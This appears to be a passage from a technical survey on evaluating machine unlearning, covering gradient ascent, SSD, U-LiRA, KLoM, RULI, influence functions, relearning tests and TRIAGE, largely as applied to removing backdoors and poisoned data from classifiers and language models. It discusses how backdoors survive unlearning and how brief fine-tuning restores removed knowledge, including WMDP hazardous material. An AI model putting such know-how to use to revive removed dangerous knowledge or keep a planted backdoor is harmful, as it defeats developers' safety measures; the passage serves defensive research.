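*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) tested gradient ascent (GA) on clean forget sets from CIFAR-10, both alone and alternating with descent on the retain set. Most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. Some GA runs seemed to succeed when there were only ten random images to forget, but finding them required choosing the step size and stopping time after seeing the comparison with retrained models. For the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. The problem may therefore be more than not knowing when to stop, since a wide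 search over settings should sometimes have found a good stopping point by chance.

### When the forget set resembles the rest

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues blame the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. In one of their examples, a logistic regression with a single weight is trained on retained examples that all have input 1 and label 1, and forgotten examples that all have input −1 and label −1. Both groups push the weight in the positive direction. Retraining on the retained examples alone would therefore give the same model, so leaving the original model unchanged would be perfect unlearning.

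Combining gradient descent on the retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set drives this model's weight to zero, where it can no longer distinguish the classes. This happens because the two average losses cancel exactly, leaving only the penalty on large weights. Early stopping wouldn't help, because the first step already moves the weight in the wrong direction.

The same argument applies to a random forget set F. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that a retrained model's accuracy on F should be close to its accuracy on new test data:

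Pr[the two accuracies differ by at least ε] ≤ 2·exp(−2|F|ε²)

For 750 examples, the chance of a difference of 5 percentage points or more is below 5%. The Gaussian test is close to this situation because it uses randomly chosen images with correct labels. A retrained model would classify most of them correctly, so an update that keeps raising the loss on them pushes the model toward the wrong result. This could explain why GA cut the classifier's accuracy to 62% in that test.

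Dependence explains less about triggered images with false labels, because a retrained model would not predict most of those labels. GA can also fail without dependence. It overshoots in the two-weight example, even though the poison there has nothing in common with the clean data.

### Is the poison concentrated in a few weights?

The explanations based on direction and missing targets apply to methods that train the model further. SSD only shrinks selected weights, and it removed a trigger but not the confusion between two classes. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger depends on a few weights that matter much more for the poison than for other data, while confused classes depend on many weights, none of which stands out in this way.

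Goel and colleagues checked this with the ratio that SSD uses to select weights, which is a weight's importance for the forget set relative to its importance for the other data. For the trigger, a few weights had ratios as high as about 800. For the confused classes, the highest ratio was below 200. SSD can shrink the trigger's outlying weights, but it has no small group of weights to target for the confused classes. Goel and colleagues add that developers already use pruning, which removes selected weights, against backdoors.

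The two-weight model is an extreme case of concentration. Suppose it is trained on 99 clean examples and one poisoned one. Only the poisoned example has a gradient for w₂, so the importance of w₂ for the forget set is 100 times its average over all the data. With a threshold of α = 10 and a dampening constant of λ = 1, SSD would multiply w₂ by 0.01, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.009, almost exactly the retrained value. Mislabeled cats, by contrast, affect the same weights as correctly labeled ones, so shrinking those weights would damage what the model learned from both.

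The evidence is suggestive, but the two ratios may not be comparable. If SSD divides by the importance on all the training data, as the original version does, no ratio can exceed the size of the training set divided by the size of the forget set. With 50,000 training images, this limit is 1,000 for a forget set of 50 images and 100 for a forget set of 500. On CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues corrupted ten times as many images in the confusion test as in the trigger test, so some of the difference between the highest ratios could come from the size of the forget set. Repeating the comparison with forget sets of equal size would show whether it does.

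Concentration also doesn't explain why SSD lowered ordinary accuracy by about 9 points when it removed the trigger. If the selected weights served only the trigger, shrinking them should have done little harm. Schoepf and colleagues traced part of the damage to poor tuning and unreliable importance estimates. The poison could therefore still be concentrated, but the weights SSD selects are an imperfect guide to where it is.

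Making a network sparser also worked in a case where concentration gives no reason to expect it to. In the *MUBox* tests by Li and colleagues, ℓ₁-sparsity, which fine-tunes the network with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero, gave the best overall result on 5,000 labels flipped between pairs of classes. That poison resembles the confused classes on which SSD failed. Perhaps the clean data contributed more to this result than the penalty did, since they contained many correctly labeled examples of the same classes.

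SSD's failure on Gaussian noise fits the hypothesis more easily, because 750 independent noise patterns have no common feature for a few weights to represent. Its failure against gradient matching might have a similar cause, but Pawelczyk and colleagues did not report importance ratios for either attack. A more direct test would be to remove only the outlier weights from a poisoned network and check whether this stops the attack without lowering accuracy on clean data.

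## How is an unlearned model compared with a retrained one?

A researcher who has the resources to retrain a model can compare the retrained model directly with the unlearned one. Researchers compare the two models' outputs, such as how confident each model is in the correct label of an image. Comparing their parameters is of little use, because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of parameters without changing any of the model's answers.

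### Why one model of each kind is not enough

Since random seeds alone make models differ, researchers have to train many of each kind. A convenient way to see why is the margin, a number that shows how strongly a model favours the correct label. If p is the probability that the model gives this label, one common version is

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

A margin of 0 corresponds to a p of 50%, and a margin of 2 to 88%. Suppose the margins of retrained models on a certain image follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A developer retrains once and gets a margin of 2, while the unlearned model has a margin of 0.5. This gap of 1.5 does not by itself show that unlearning failed, because 29% of pairs of retrained models would differ by at least as much. If the developer had 100 models of each kind, with average margins of 2 and 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 1, the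 difference would be more than ten standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained 100 models on CIFAR-10 and then used SCRUB to unlearn the same image from each. The models differed only in the order of the training batches. A strong membership test gave an average probability of more than 90% that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong for ten of the models. A developer with one of those ten would have thought that the image was gone.

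### Average-case and per-example tests

The standard membership test applies one threshold to all examples. Hayes and colleagues argue that such average-case tests understate what remains, because some images are much easier to classify than others. Suppose an easy image has a margin near 5 in models that never trained on it and near 7 in models that unlearned it, while a hard image has margins near −1 and 1. A threshold of 6 separates the two groups of models for the easy image, and a threshold of 0 separates them for the hard one, but no single threshold works for both.

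A per-example test uses a separate rule for each image. Hayes and colleagues built one called U-LiRA by adapting LiRA, a likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. In their main experiment, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each image is then in the training data of about 128 models.
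2. For each classifier, choose 40 random forget sets of 200 images from a single class, and run the unlearning method on each set separately. This gives 10,240 unlearned models.
3. Use half of these as shadow models, from which the tester learns what to expect, and keep the other half as targets for the test.
4. For each image in the class, take 128 shadow models that unlearned it and 128 that never trained on it. Record the margin φ(p) in each.
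5. Fit one normal distribution to the first group of margins, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and another to the second group, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀².
6. Measure the margin o of the same image in a target model, and compute

Pr[unlearned] = N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) / [N(o; μ₁, σ₁²) + N(o; μ₀, σ₀²)]

Here N(o; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at o. If the result is above one half, the tester guesses that the model trained on the image and then unlearned it. The tester repeats this for equal numbers of unlearned and never-seen images, and the guesses should be 50% accurate if the unlearning is exact.

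For example, suppose the unlearned margins have mean 0.5, the never-seen margins have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A target model with a margin of 1 then has a 59% probability of having been unlearned. The cutoff is halfway between the means, at 1.25, and the tester would be right about 77% of the time. Here the unlearning method has lowered the model's confidence too much, leaving it less confident about the image than if it had never trained on it. U-LiRA detects this error as well as incomplete unlearning.

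### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with the best average-case test they could find. Before unlearning, both tests were more than 78% accurate. After SCRUB or ℓ₁-sparsity, the two most effective methods, the average-case test was less than 55% accurate, which is close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. But the two tests ranked the methods in a similar order, so an average-case test, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it makes them all look more effective than they are.

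The language model results were worse. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google model, on 1,000 ordinary questions with good answers and 300 examples to unlearn later. A third of the 300 were false or adversarial answers, such as that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard, which they called poison. The others were random strings and invented private information. They tried to unlearn one group at a time with GD or GA. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher, except on the random strings, where it fell sharply after two epochs of unlearning and then rose again as the models overshot.

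Those figures may exaggerate the failure. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 extra examples, whereas proper retraining would have left out only the group being unlearned, so even perfect unlearning might have produced a detectable difference. Each distribution also came from only ten models, and the test measured only the loss on the false answers, not whether those answers had made the model less truthful on other questions.

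Hayes and colleagues also tried to design a method that would pass their test. It stopped unlearning each random string once the model assigned that string a probability as low as models never trained on it did. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings further lowered the probability of those the method had already stopped unlearning.

U-LiRA can also miss differences, because it fits a normal curve to margins that don't always follow a normal distribution. If an unlearning method overshoots in half of the runs and falls short in the other half, the margins form two peaks, and the fitted curve may look just like the curve for never-seen images. In an artificial case of this kind, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. Its accuracy rose to nearly 80% when Hayes and colleagues replaced the normal curve with a kernel density estimate, a smooth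 curve that follows the shape of the data.

### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions directly, with a score called KLoM, for "KL divergence of margins". They train 100 models without the forget set, and another 100 on all the data, which they then unlearn. For an input x, the score is

KLoM(x) = KL(margins of the retrained models ‖ margins of the unlearned models)

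where KL is the same divergence as in the unlearning methods above. A score of zero means that the distributions are identical. Like the (ε, δ) definition, KLoM compares distributions, but it replaces the parameters with one output per input.

When both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, the score has a simple form. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at a margin m is

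[(m − μ_U)² − (m − μ_R)²] / 2σ²

where μ_R is the mean for retrained models and μ_U the mean for unlearned ones. Averaged over the retrained models' margins, the first square comes to σ² + (μ_R − μ_U)² and the second to σ². The difference leaves

KLoM = (μ_R − μ_U)² / 2σ²

With means of 2 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1, the score is 1.5² / 2 = 1.125. KLoM also detects a difference in spread. If both means were 2 but the unlearned margins had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the score would be about 0.32.

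Georgiev and colleagues limit the margins to the range from −100 to 100, sort them into 20 bins and compare the shares in each bin, rather than assuming normal distributions. They count an empty bin's share as 0.00001 to keep the divergence finite, which caps the score at about 12. The score also depends on where the bins are placed. With 20 equal bins across the whole range, each 10 wide, the score in the example would be about 0.28 instead of 1.125.

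Scores also vary by chance. One retrained model out of 100 adds about 0.07 to the score if its margin falls in a bin with no unlearned models. Two sets of retrained models compared with each other would therefore rarely score exactly zero, and their score is the fair baseline for an unlearning method.

### Why a ruined model can pass U-LiRA

Suppose an unlearning method destroys a ten-class classifier, so that it gives every class a probability of 10% for every image. Its margin is then −2.2 for every image, whether or not it was trained on that image. The two groups of shadow models in U-LiRA have identical margins, so the tester can only guess. The published algorithm instead takes the never-seen margins from retrained models. A margin of −2.2 then always matches the unlearned group, so the tester always guesses "unlearned", which is right for the unlearned images and wrong for the others,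 and the accuracy is again 50%.

KLoM compares the distribution of the ruined models' margins with that of retrained models' margins on the same image. If the retrained margins are around 2, the two distributions hardly overlap, and the score is around 10.

Georgiev and colleagues saw this weakness of U-LiRA when they ran GA with too large a step size. The U-LiRA result came close to a perfect 50%, but accuracy on new images fell by 20%. A U-LiRA result is therefore meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy. This matters for poisoning because GA also reduced poisoned classifiers to chance accuracy in experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

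### Separating privacy from efficacy

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that earlier tests mix two questions. One is privacy, or whether someone who has only the unlearned model can work out that an example was once in its training data. The other is efficacy, or whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. Their test, called RULI, answers them separately by comparing three groups of models for each example:

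| Group | Trained on the example? | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Yes | Removed this example, along with others |
| Held-out | No | Removed other examples |
| Retrained | No | None |

For an output o, the two likelihood ratios are

privacy: Λ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | held-out)

efficacy: Ψ = p(o | unlearned) / p(o | retrained)

The groups without the example differ because unlearning can change how a model responds to images it never trained on. The ruined classifier, an extreme case, gives the same outputs for unlearned and held-out images, so it passes the privacy test. It fails the efficacy test because a retrained model would classify most images correctly. In their image experiments, Hayes and colleagues took the never-seen margins from models that had unlearned other images, so they measured what RULI calls privacy. Efficacy matters more for poisoning because a developer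 wants the model that would have existed without the attack.

RULI also changes which examples to test. Naderloui and colleagues use an ordinary membership attack to find images that models memorize strongly, place them in a forget set with images that models hardly memorize, and test only the strongly memorized ones. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Exact unlearning would give 50% for both accuracies and 1% for both true positive rates.

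| Method | Privacy: accuracy | Privacy: true positives at a 1% false positive rate | Efficacy: accuracy | Efficacy: true positives at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁-sparsity | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

ℓ₁-sparsity nearly passes the privacy test, yet a tester can easily distinguish its models from retrained ones. SCRUB does worse on privacy but comes closer to retraining. A developer who looked only at privacy would pick ℓ₁-sparsity, which is probably the wrong choice if the aim is to restore the model.

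For privacy, the choice of images made more difference than RULI's new likelihood ratio. On random images from one class, U-LiRA had a true positive rate of 1.1% for SCRUB. Using strongly memorized images instead raised this to 8.6%, and also using RULI's ratio raised it to 11.8%. For ℓ₁-sparsity, U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the same images.

U-LiRA was also less accurate in Naderloui and colleagues' experiments than in the original study. On random images from one class, it was right 53.75% of the time for SCRUB and 50.2% for ℓ₁-sparsity. They used their own version of the test, which may not match the original exactly. The results may also differ because their classifiers reached at least 88% accuracy on new images, while those in the original study reached 73% and had probably memorized more of their training data. How much a test detects therefore depends on the original training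 as well as the unlearning method.

### Which inputs to check

A model can score well on the forget set even if unlearning has made it worse on other inputs, so Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM on the forget set, the retain set and new images. They found that earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

Other studies confirm that the retain set needs its own check. Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA became more successful after NegGrad+ on nearly 70% of the retained images in the class they tested. Naderloui and colleagues tested retained images that models memorize strongly. Retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers got 96% of these right, but unlearned classifiers averaged only 65% across four methods. The drop was not visible in the usual measure, accuracy on the whole retain set, which was still between 94% and 98%.

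Averages can also hide failures in the forget set. If 90 of 100 forgotten images have a KLoM of 0.1 and the other ten have a KLoM of 8, the average is 0.89, which may seem acceptable. Georgiev and colleagues also report the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of inputs do not exceed. In this example, it would be 8.

### Slightly perturbed inputs

An unlearned model may also match a retrained one on the forgotten images themselves but differ on nearly identical images. *The Unseen Threat*, from January 2026, calls one form of this difference residual knowledge. For an image x with label y, it is the ratio

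r(x, y) = Pr[the unlearned model labels x′ as y] / Pr[the retrained model labels x′ as y]

where x′ is a copy of x with a small random perturbation. The paper estimates the ratio by adding noise to each forgotten image 100 times. If the unlearned model recognizes 90 of the copies and the retrained model 60, the ratio is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still knows something about the image.

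On CIFAR-10, with half of one class as the forget set, over 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge at a perturbation size of about 0.03. After GD and CFk, the average ratio stayed high, much as in the original model. After GA and SSD, it was below 1 even without noise, which suggests that these methods removed too much. NGD, NegGrad+, EUk and SCRUB reduced residual knowledge more successfully.

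The ratio compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, so some of the 7% may come from differences in random seeds. Even two retrained models would tend to have an average ratio above 1. Suppose one of them recognizes 90 noisy copies of a first image and 60 of a second, and the other recognizes 60 of the first and 90 of the second. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08. Comparing pairs of retrained models in the same way would show how much of the effect comes from unlearning.

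*The Unseen Threat* also argues that some disagreement near forgotten inputs is inevitable, even for a method that satisfies the (ε, δ) definition. In high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to the boundary of any sizeable region, so a small change can move an input into a region where the models disagree. But the proof's guarantee is weak. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it implies only about a 2% probability of disagreement, and with δ = 0 it implies nothing.

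### Adapting the tests to poison

These tests mostly used clean forget sets, and a tester who applied them unchanged to poisoned data could easily miss the attack. If an attack affects one image among 10,000 test images, a KLoM of 10 on that image adds only 0.001 to the average, and the 95th percentile would not show it. Ordinary test images don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so every score could be close to zero while the backdoor still works.

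The tester therefore has to measure KLoM on the inputs the attacker cares about, such as test images with the trigger added or the chosen target. The margin should be computed for the attacker's label, because a model can become less sure of the right answer without becoming more sure of the attacker's. Slightly altered triggers are also worth testing, for the same reason that noisy copies of forgotten images are.

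When the developer has found only part of the poison, KLoM needs reference models trained without any of the poison, as corrective unlearning does. The definition permits this because Georgiev and colleagues allow any useful reference models that don't depend on the forget set.

U-LiRA splits the data at random, so it needs a different training design for poisoning. If 500 images carried the trigger, each half would contain about 250 of them, and about 100 were enough to create the backdoor in the tests by Goel and colleagues. A model that had never trained on a particular triggered image would still have learned the trigger from the others. Models that had trained on that image and models that hadn't would therefore respond to the trigger in much the same way, and the test would find little. The tester should instead include all the poison in the training data of some models and none of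 it in that of others.

Even the adapted scores measure difference rather than harm. Suppose the margin of the attacker's label on triggered images averages −5 in retrained models and −2 in unlearned ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. KLoM would be 4.5, which is a large difference. But a margin of −2 gives the attacker's label a probability of only 12%, so the attack would usually fail.

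A test may miss rare failures. If a backdoor survives in 1% of unlearning runs, a test of 100 unlearned models has a 37% chance of including none with the backdoor.

### The cost in models

| Test | Models trained | Unlearning runs for each method |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA on CIFAR-10 | 256 | 10,240 |
| U-LiRA on PaLM 2 | 40 (fine-tuned) | 60 |
| KLoM, for one forget set | 200 | 100 |
| RULI on CIFAR-10 | 90 shadow models | 90 |
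| Residual knowledge, for one comparison | 2 | 1 |

Hayes and colleagues report a total of 2,400 models for PaLM 2, but the procedure they describe produces 40 fine-tuned models and, with two methods, 120 unlearned ones. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and that U-LiRA takes 270 times as much. The estimate of 36 seems too low, because their design needs 90 shadow models to give each image 30 in each role.

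Testing KLoM on several clean forget sets takes less compute than you would expect from the table, because the same 100 original models can be used for all of them. Targeted poison doesn't allow this, because each target needs its own poisoned images and therefore its own 100 poisoned models. Repeating the test for the roughly 29 usable targets in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues would take 2,900 poisoned models, plus the retrained ones.

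Retraining this many models is manageable for small image classifiers. U-LiRA was feasible on PaLM 2 only because each model needed a short fine-tuning run on at most 1,300 examples. If the poison were in the pretraining data, 100 retrained models would require 100 pretraining runs.

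## How can influence be measured when retraining is impossible?

U-LiRA and KLoM both need retrained models, which the developer of a large language model usually can't afford. The Gaussian test needs only one training run, but someone has to plant the noise before it starts. A developer with neither retrained models nor planted noise can still check whether a known trigger works. To learn more, the developer has to use a cheaper substitute for the retrained model, such as a calculation, a short round of extra training or a much smaller model.

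### Estimating the effect of retraining

An influence function estimates how a model's parameters would change if training had left out certain examples. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, derive this version for a whole forget set:

θ_retrained − θ ≈ [ρ / (1 − ρ)] · H⁻¹ · g

- g is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set.
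- H is the Hessian of the average loss on the retain set, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the step long where the retained data hardly resist a change and short where they resist strongly.
- ρ is the forget set's share of the training data. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) weighs the forget set against everything else.

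The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the total loss, where the gradients from the forget set and the retain set cancel out. Deleting the forget set leaves only the retain set's gradient, and dividing that gradient by the curvature gives the approximate distance to the new minimum.

For example, suppose a model outputs the same number w for every input and has loss ½(w − y)². Training on 90 clean examples with label 0 and 10 poisoned ones with label 1 gives w = 0.1. The gradient on the poisoned examples is then g = 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, the second derivative is H = 1, and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is ρ/(1 − ρ) = 1/9. The estimated change is −0.1, which brings w to 0, the value that retraining on the clean examples would give. The estimate is exact because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the error grows roughly with the square of the change.

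The developer can predict how retraining would affect an attack by multiplying the estimated parameter change by the gradient of the relevant output, such as the margin of the attacker's label on a triggered input, and then compare the unlearned model with that prediction. The calculation must start from the original model, because an unlearned model is no longer at a minimum of the total loss. *When unlearning is free* (2025) uses the same kind of approximation to estimate how the test loss would change without a given set of points.

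### Why the estimates are fragile

Influence functions assume a convex and locally smooth loss, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes, but these assumptions do not hold for deep networks. Retraining a deep network may lead to a different minimum of the loss, which the formula can't predict from the local slope and curvature. The survey adds that targeted prompts can still extract memorized information after influence-based updates.

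The Hessian may also have no inverse. In the two-weight model described earlier, no clean input involves w₂, so the retain loss has zero curvature in that direction. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With 99 clean examples and 1 poisoned example, the correct change to w₂ is −0.9. The formula gives −0.10 with a damping constant of 0.01, −1.01 with 0.001 and −10.1 with 0.0001. So in the kind of direction where a backdoor can survive, the estimate depends almost entirely on an arbitrary damping constant.

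The Hessian is also too large to store. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, or about 10¹⁷ entries for the version of GPT-2 in the earlier experiments. Researchers therefore approximate H⁻¹g with an iterative solver, and the answer can depend on the solver. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions in deep networks do not approximate retraining. They come closer to predicting how the model would change if it lost the example but had to stay near its current parameters and predictions.

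Estimating the influence of each example in a group separately and adding up the results causes additional errors, because each estimate assumes that all the other examples stay in the training data. In the model with 10 poisoned examples, the separate estimates add up to −0.091 instead of −0.1. If half of the 100 examples are poisoned, they add up to −0.25 instead of −0.5. Computing g for the whole group avoids this error, but removing a large group usually changes the model more, which makes the approximation less accurate.

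Detecting poisoned examples requires less precision than measuring the effect that remains after unlearning. A detector such as Δ-Influence only has to rank the poisoned examples above the clean ones, whereas a test of unlearning has to estimate the size of the effect.

### A controlled test of influence in unlearning

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether influence estimates can help with unlearning. They used deep perturbation learning (DPL), which slightly alters training images so that a gradient step on them should move the parameters in the estimated direction. They asked whether DPL could remove data by itself, preserve accuracy while another method removed the data, or give AMUN, an existing unlearning method, a faster start. They compared each use with its own simple baseline and judged it by its own success criteria, set before the final comparison.

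The main experiments removed 5,000 random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The team ran these experiments with three pairs of random seeds and retrained a model for each pair. They first had to correct the public code, which calculated the alterations on cropped, flipped and rescaled images but applied them to the originals. The code was also supposed to alter the labels, but the changes were too small to register in the number format it used.

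DPL did not remove the data with any of the three pairs of seeds. In the most detailed run, its best model correctly classified 100% of the images it was meant to forget, compared with 94.6% for the retrained model. Its average difference from the retrained model, across accuracy and membership scores, was 4.4, compared with 1.7 for SalUn and 3.9 for AMUN. DPL met the criteria for preserving accuracy with only one pair of seeds. As a starting point for AMUN, it never beat both simpler options, and it took about a third longer than the faster of the two.

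The solver was far from an accurate answer, so these results don't show that an accurate influence estimate would fail. After the standard 20 iterations, about 98% of the equation it was meant to solve remained unexplained, and 80 iterations hardly improved this. The alterations calculated after 20 and 80 iterations differed in direction by about 77 degrees. Altering images may also be a poor way to produce the desired change in the parameters, even when the estimate is right. The study didn't test poisoned data, since the forgotten images were clean, but it suggests that anyone who uses an influence estimate as a substitute for retraining should first check whether the solver has converged.

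### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the developer briefly trains the unlearned model on related data and checks whether the removed behaviour returns. A model that still holds the information should need only a little training to express it again.

In a 2025 experiment by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, a language model unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. BLUR, a benchmark from the same year, reported that training on text about a closely related topic restored forgotten content best. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this was partly because the related datasets were larger, so models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage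 disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text worked about as well as related text.

The researchers then compared how topic and sentence form affect relearning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them with GA, NPO or SCRUB. After unlearning, they trained it on one of two relearning sets and checked whether it again gave the full names of those ten authors. The first set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, and it restored the forgotten names more often with all three methods. After 50 steps of GA, for example, the first set restored no names, but a few updates on the second restored some. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but the second set restored them fully.

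These names are unusually strong evidence of residual influence, because a model that had never trained on the ten authors could hardly guess an invented name such as "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from questions about other people. Success with the first relearning set would have been weaker evidence, because that set contains the forgotten names, and a model that had never seen them could have learned them during the test.

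For most behaviours, fast relearning proves residual influence only if a clean model, one never trained on the poisoned data, learns more slowly. Suppose an unlearned model responds to a trigger 2% of the time, and 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 50 poisoned examples. If a clean model also reaches 80% after 50 examples, the test shows only that the backdoor is easy to teach. If the clean model reaches only 5%, the unlearned model has retained some influence from the original poisoning.

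The same problem affects a test on image classifiers by Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*. They made classifiers unlearn a whole class and found that ordinary fine-tuning on a few images mostly failed to bring it back. They succeeded more directly by averaging the network's internal representations of a few images from the class and replacing the class's weights in the final layer with this average. Even one image could be enough, with a loss of at most 1 percentage point in accuracy on the other classes. Passing the ordinary relearning test had therefore been falsely reassuring. But the averaging technique comes from few-shot learning, where it is used to recognize classes that the network has never trained on. A network retrained without the class might also pass as "relearned", so success alone doesn't show that the class left a trace.

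If the poison arrived during fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning can serve as the control. If it came from pretraining, the developer could fine-tune one copy of the unlearned model on the old trigger and another on a newly invented trigger of the same kind, with the same response. If the old backdoor returned much faster than the new one formed, that would suggest some of the poison's influence remained. Equal speed would be less informative. Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors in the same model can be linked, so traces of the old one might speed up both.

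### What the TRIAGE scores measure

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure where an unlearning method has changed a model. Their main score, CoFi (for "Concept Fisher"), uses the same kind of quantity as SSD's importance. For each parameter θᵢ and a set of texts C, it is

Fᵢ(C) = average over the texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

The score compares the list of these values before unlearning (F) with the list afterwards (F′):

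ΔCoFi(C) = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

A second score, CHess, does the same with second derivatives, so it measures changes in the curvature of the loss. As Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, neither score can show whether the model has lost the knowledge, suppressed it or come to express it in another way. The percentage change in a score also isn't the share of knowledge removed. A method called RMU raised one model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on the forget texts about 10,000-fold, yet its CoFi score changed by only 7%, possibly because the calculation uses a logarithmic scale.

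TRIAGE computes the scores on three sets of texts: the forget texts, adjacent texts from the same field that the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia. The adjacency gap is the change in scores on the forget texts minus the change on the adjacent ones. A positive gap means the method affected its target more than the surrounding knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology and hacking. The last column gives the accuracy on these questions that the model regained in a relearning test.

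| Methods | CoFi change, forget texts | CoFi change, general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | At most 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| GA, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The first group regained nothing because unlearning had not removed the knowledge. The third group also regained almost nothing, but its general abilities had collapsed. A developer who looked only at relearning could have mistaken either result for success, but the CoFi scores show the difference. In the second group, the knowledge returned despite a large change on the forget texts. The relearning figures compare each model with itself before the extra training, so they don't show how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned it.

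The adjacency gap is harder to interpret because, across the 12 methods, it was practically unrelated to the corresponding gap in accuracy. DPO, which trains the model to prefer other answers, changed the scores more than twice as much on adjacent texts as on forget texts, but accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6% of its original value. The scores may reflect hidden damage or a change with no practical effect.

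TRIAGE also can't show how large the change should be, because it doesn't include a retrained model. On the invented authors, most methods produced almost no change in CoFi. They may have failed, or removing a little fine-tuning may require only a small change. Ataee and Triantafillou didn't test poison. For a backdoor, the forget texts could contain the trigger and the adjacent texts could be the same texts without it, but someone would first have to check that the scores respond to a known backdoor.

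### Rehearsing on a smaller model

A developer can also plant similar poison in a model small enough to retrain, and see which unlearning method produces a model closest to the retrained one. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1/470 of the compute of training a 13-billion-parameter model the same way. Training the 200 models needed to compute KLoM for one forget set would therefore take less than half the compute of training the larger model once, plus the compute used for unlearning.

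The rehearsal has to match the attack in the features that determine its effect. Souly and colleagues found that simple backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents, so a developer rehearsing the removal of 250 documents should plant 250 in the small model too. Indiscriminate damage depends more on the share of poisoned text, so a developer rehearsing its removal should match the share instead.

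Even a careful rehearsal may not predict what happens in the large model. In the TRIAGE experiments, RMU had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B. In the two Llama models it affected the forget texts most, but in Zephyr-7B it affected the adjacent texts at least as much. These models belong to different families, so size may not be the cause, but the results show that a method can behave differently across models. TICU, which trains a model to ignore an estimated trigger, also matched retraining less closely on larger models.

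Rehearsing the method at several sizes within one model family would show whether it gets better or worse as the model grows. A method that fails in every small model is a poor choice for the large one. A method that succeeds is worth trying, but the developer still has to test the large model directly.

### Why the final weights can't prove removal

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that a regulator or customer can't use a model's final weights as proof that it no longer depends on certain data, because different data can lead to the same weights.

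The argument relies on each training step using only the average gradient of a batch. In the model that outputs a single number, a batch with labels 1 and 5 gives the same update as a batch with labels 3 and 3. If the example with label 5 must be removed, a dishonest developer could claim to have used the second batch. The weights would be the same either way, so the model would count as both unlearned and not unlearned.

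A training log isn't proof that a model was trained without a particular example either. The log records the batches and the weights after each step, so an auditor can repeat each step and check that the result is nearly the same. But the developer could replace every batch that contains the unwanted example with one that produces almost the same update, and leave the weights unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that it becomes easier with larger batches, because the average updates from large random batches from the same source are close to one another. If σ² measures how much the update from a single example varies, the chance that the average over b examples differs from its expected value by at least ε is at most σ²/(bε²).

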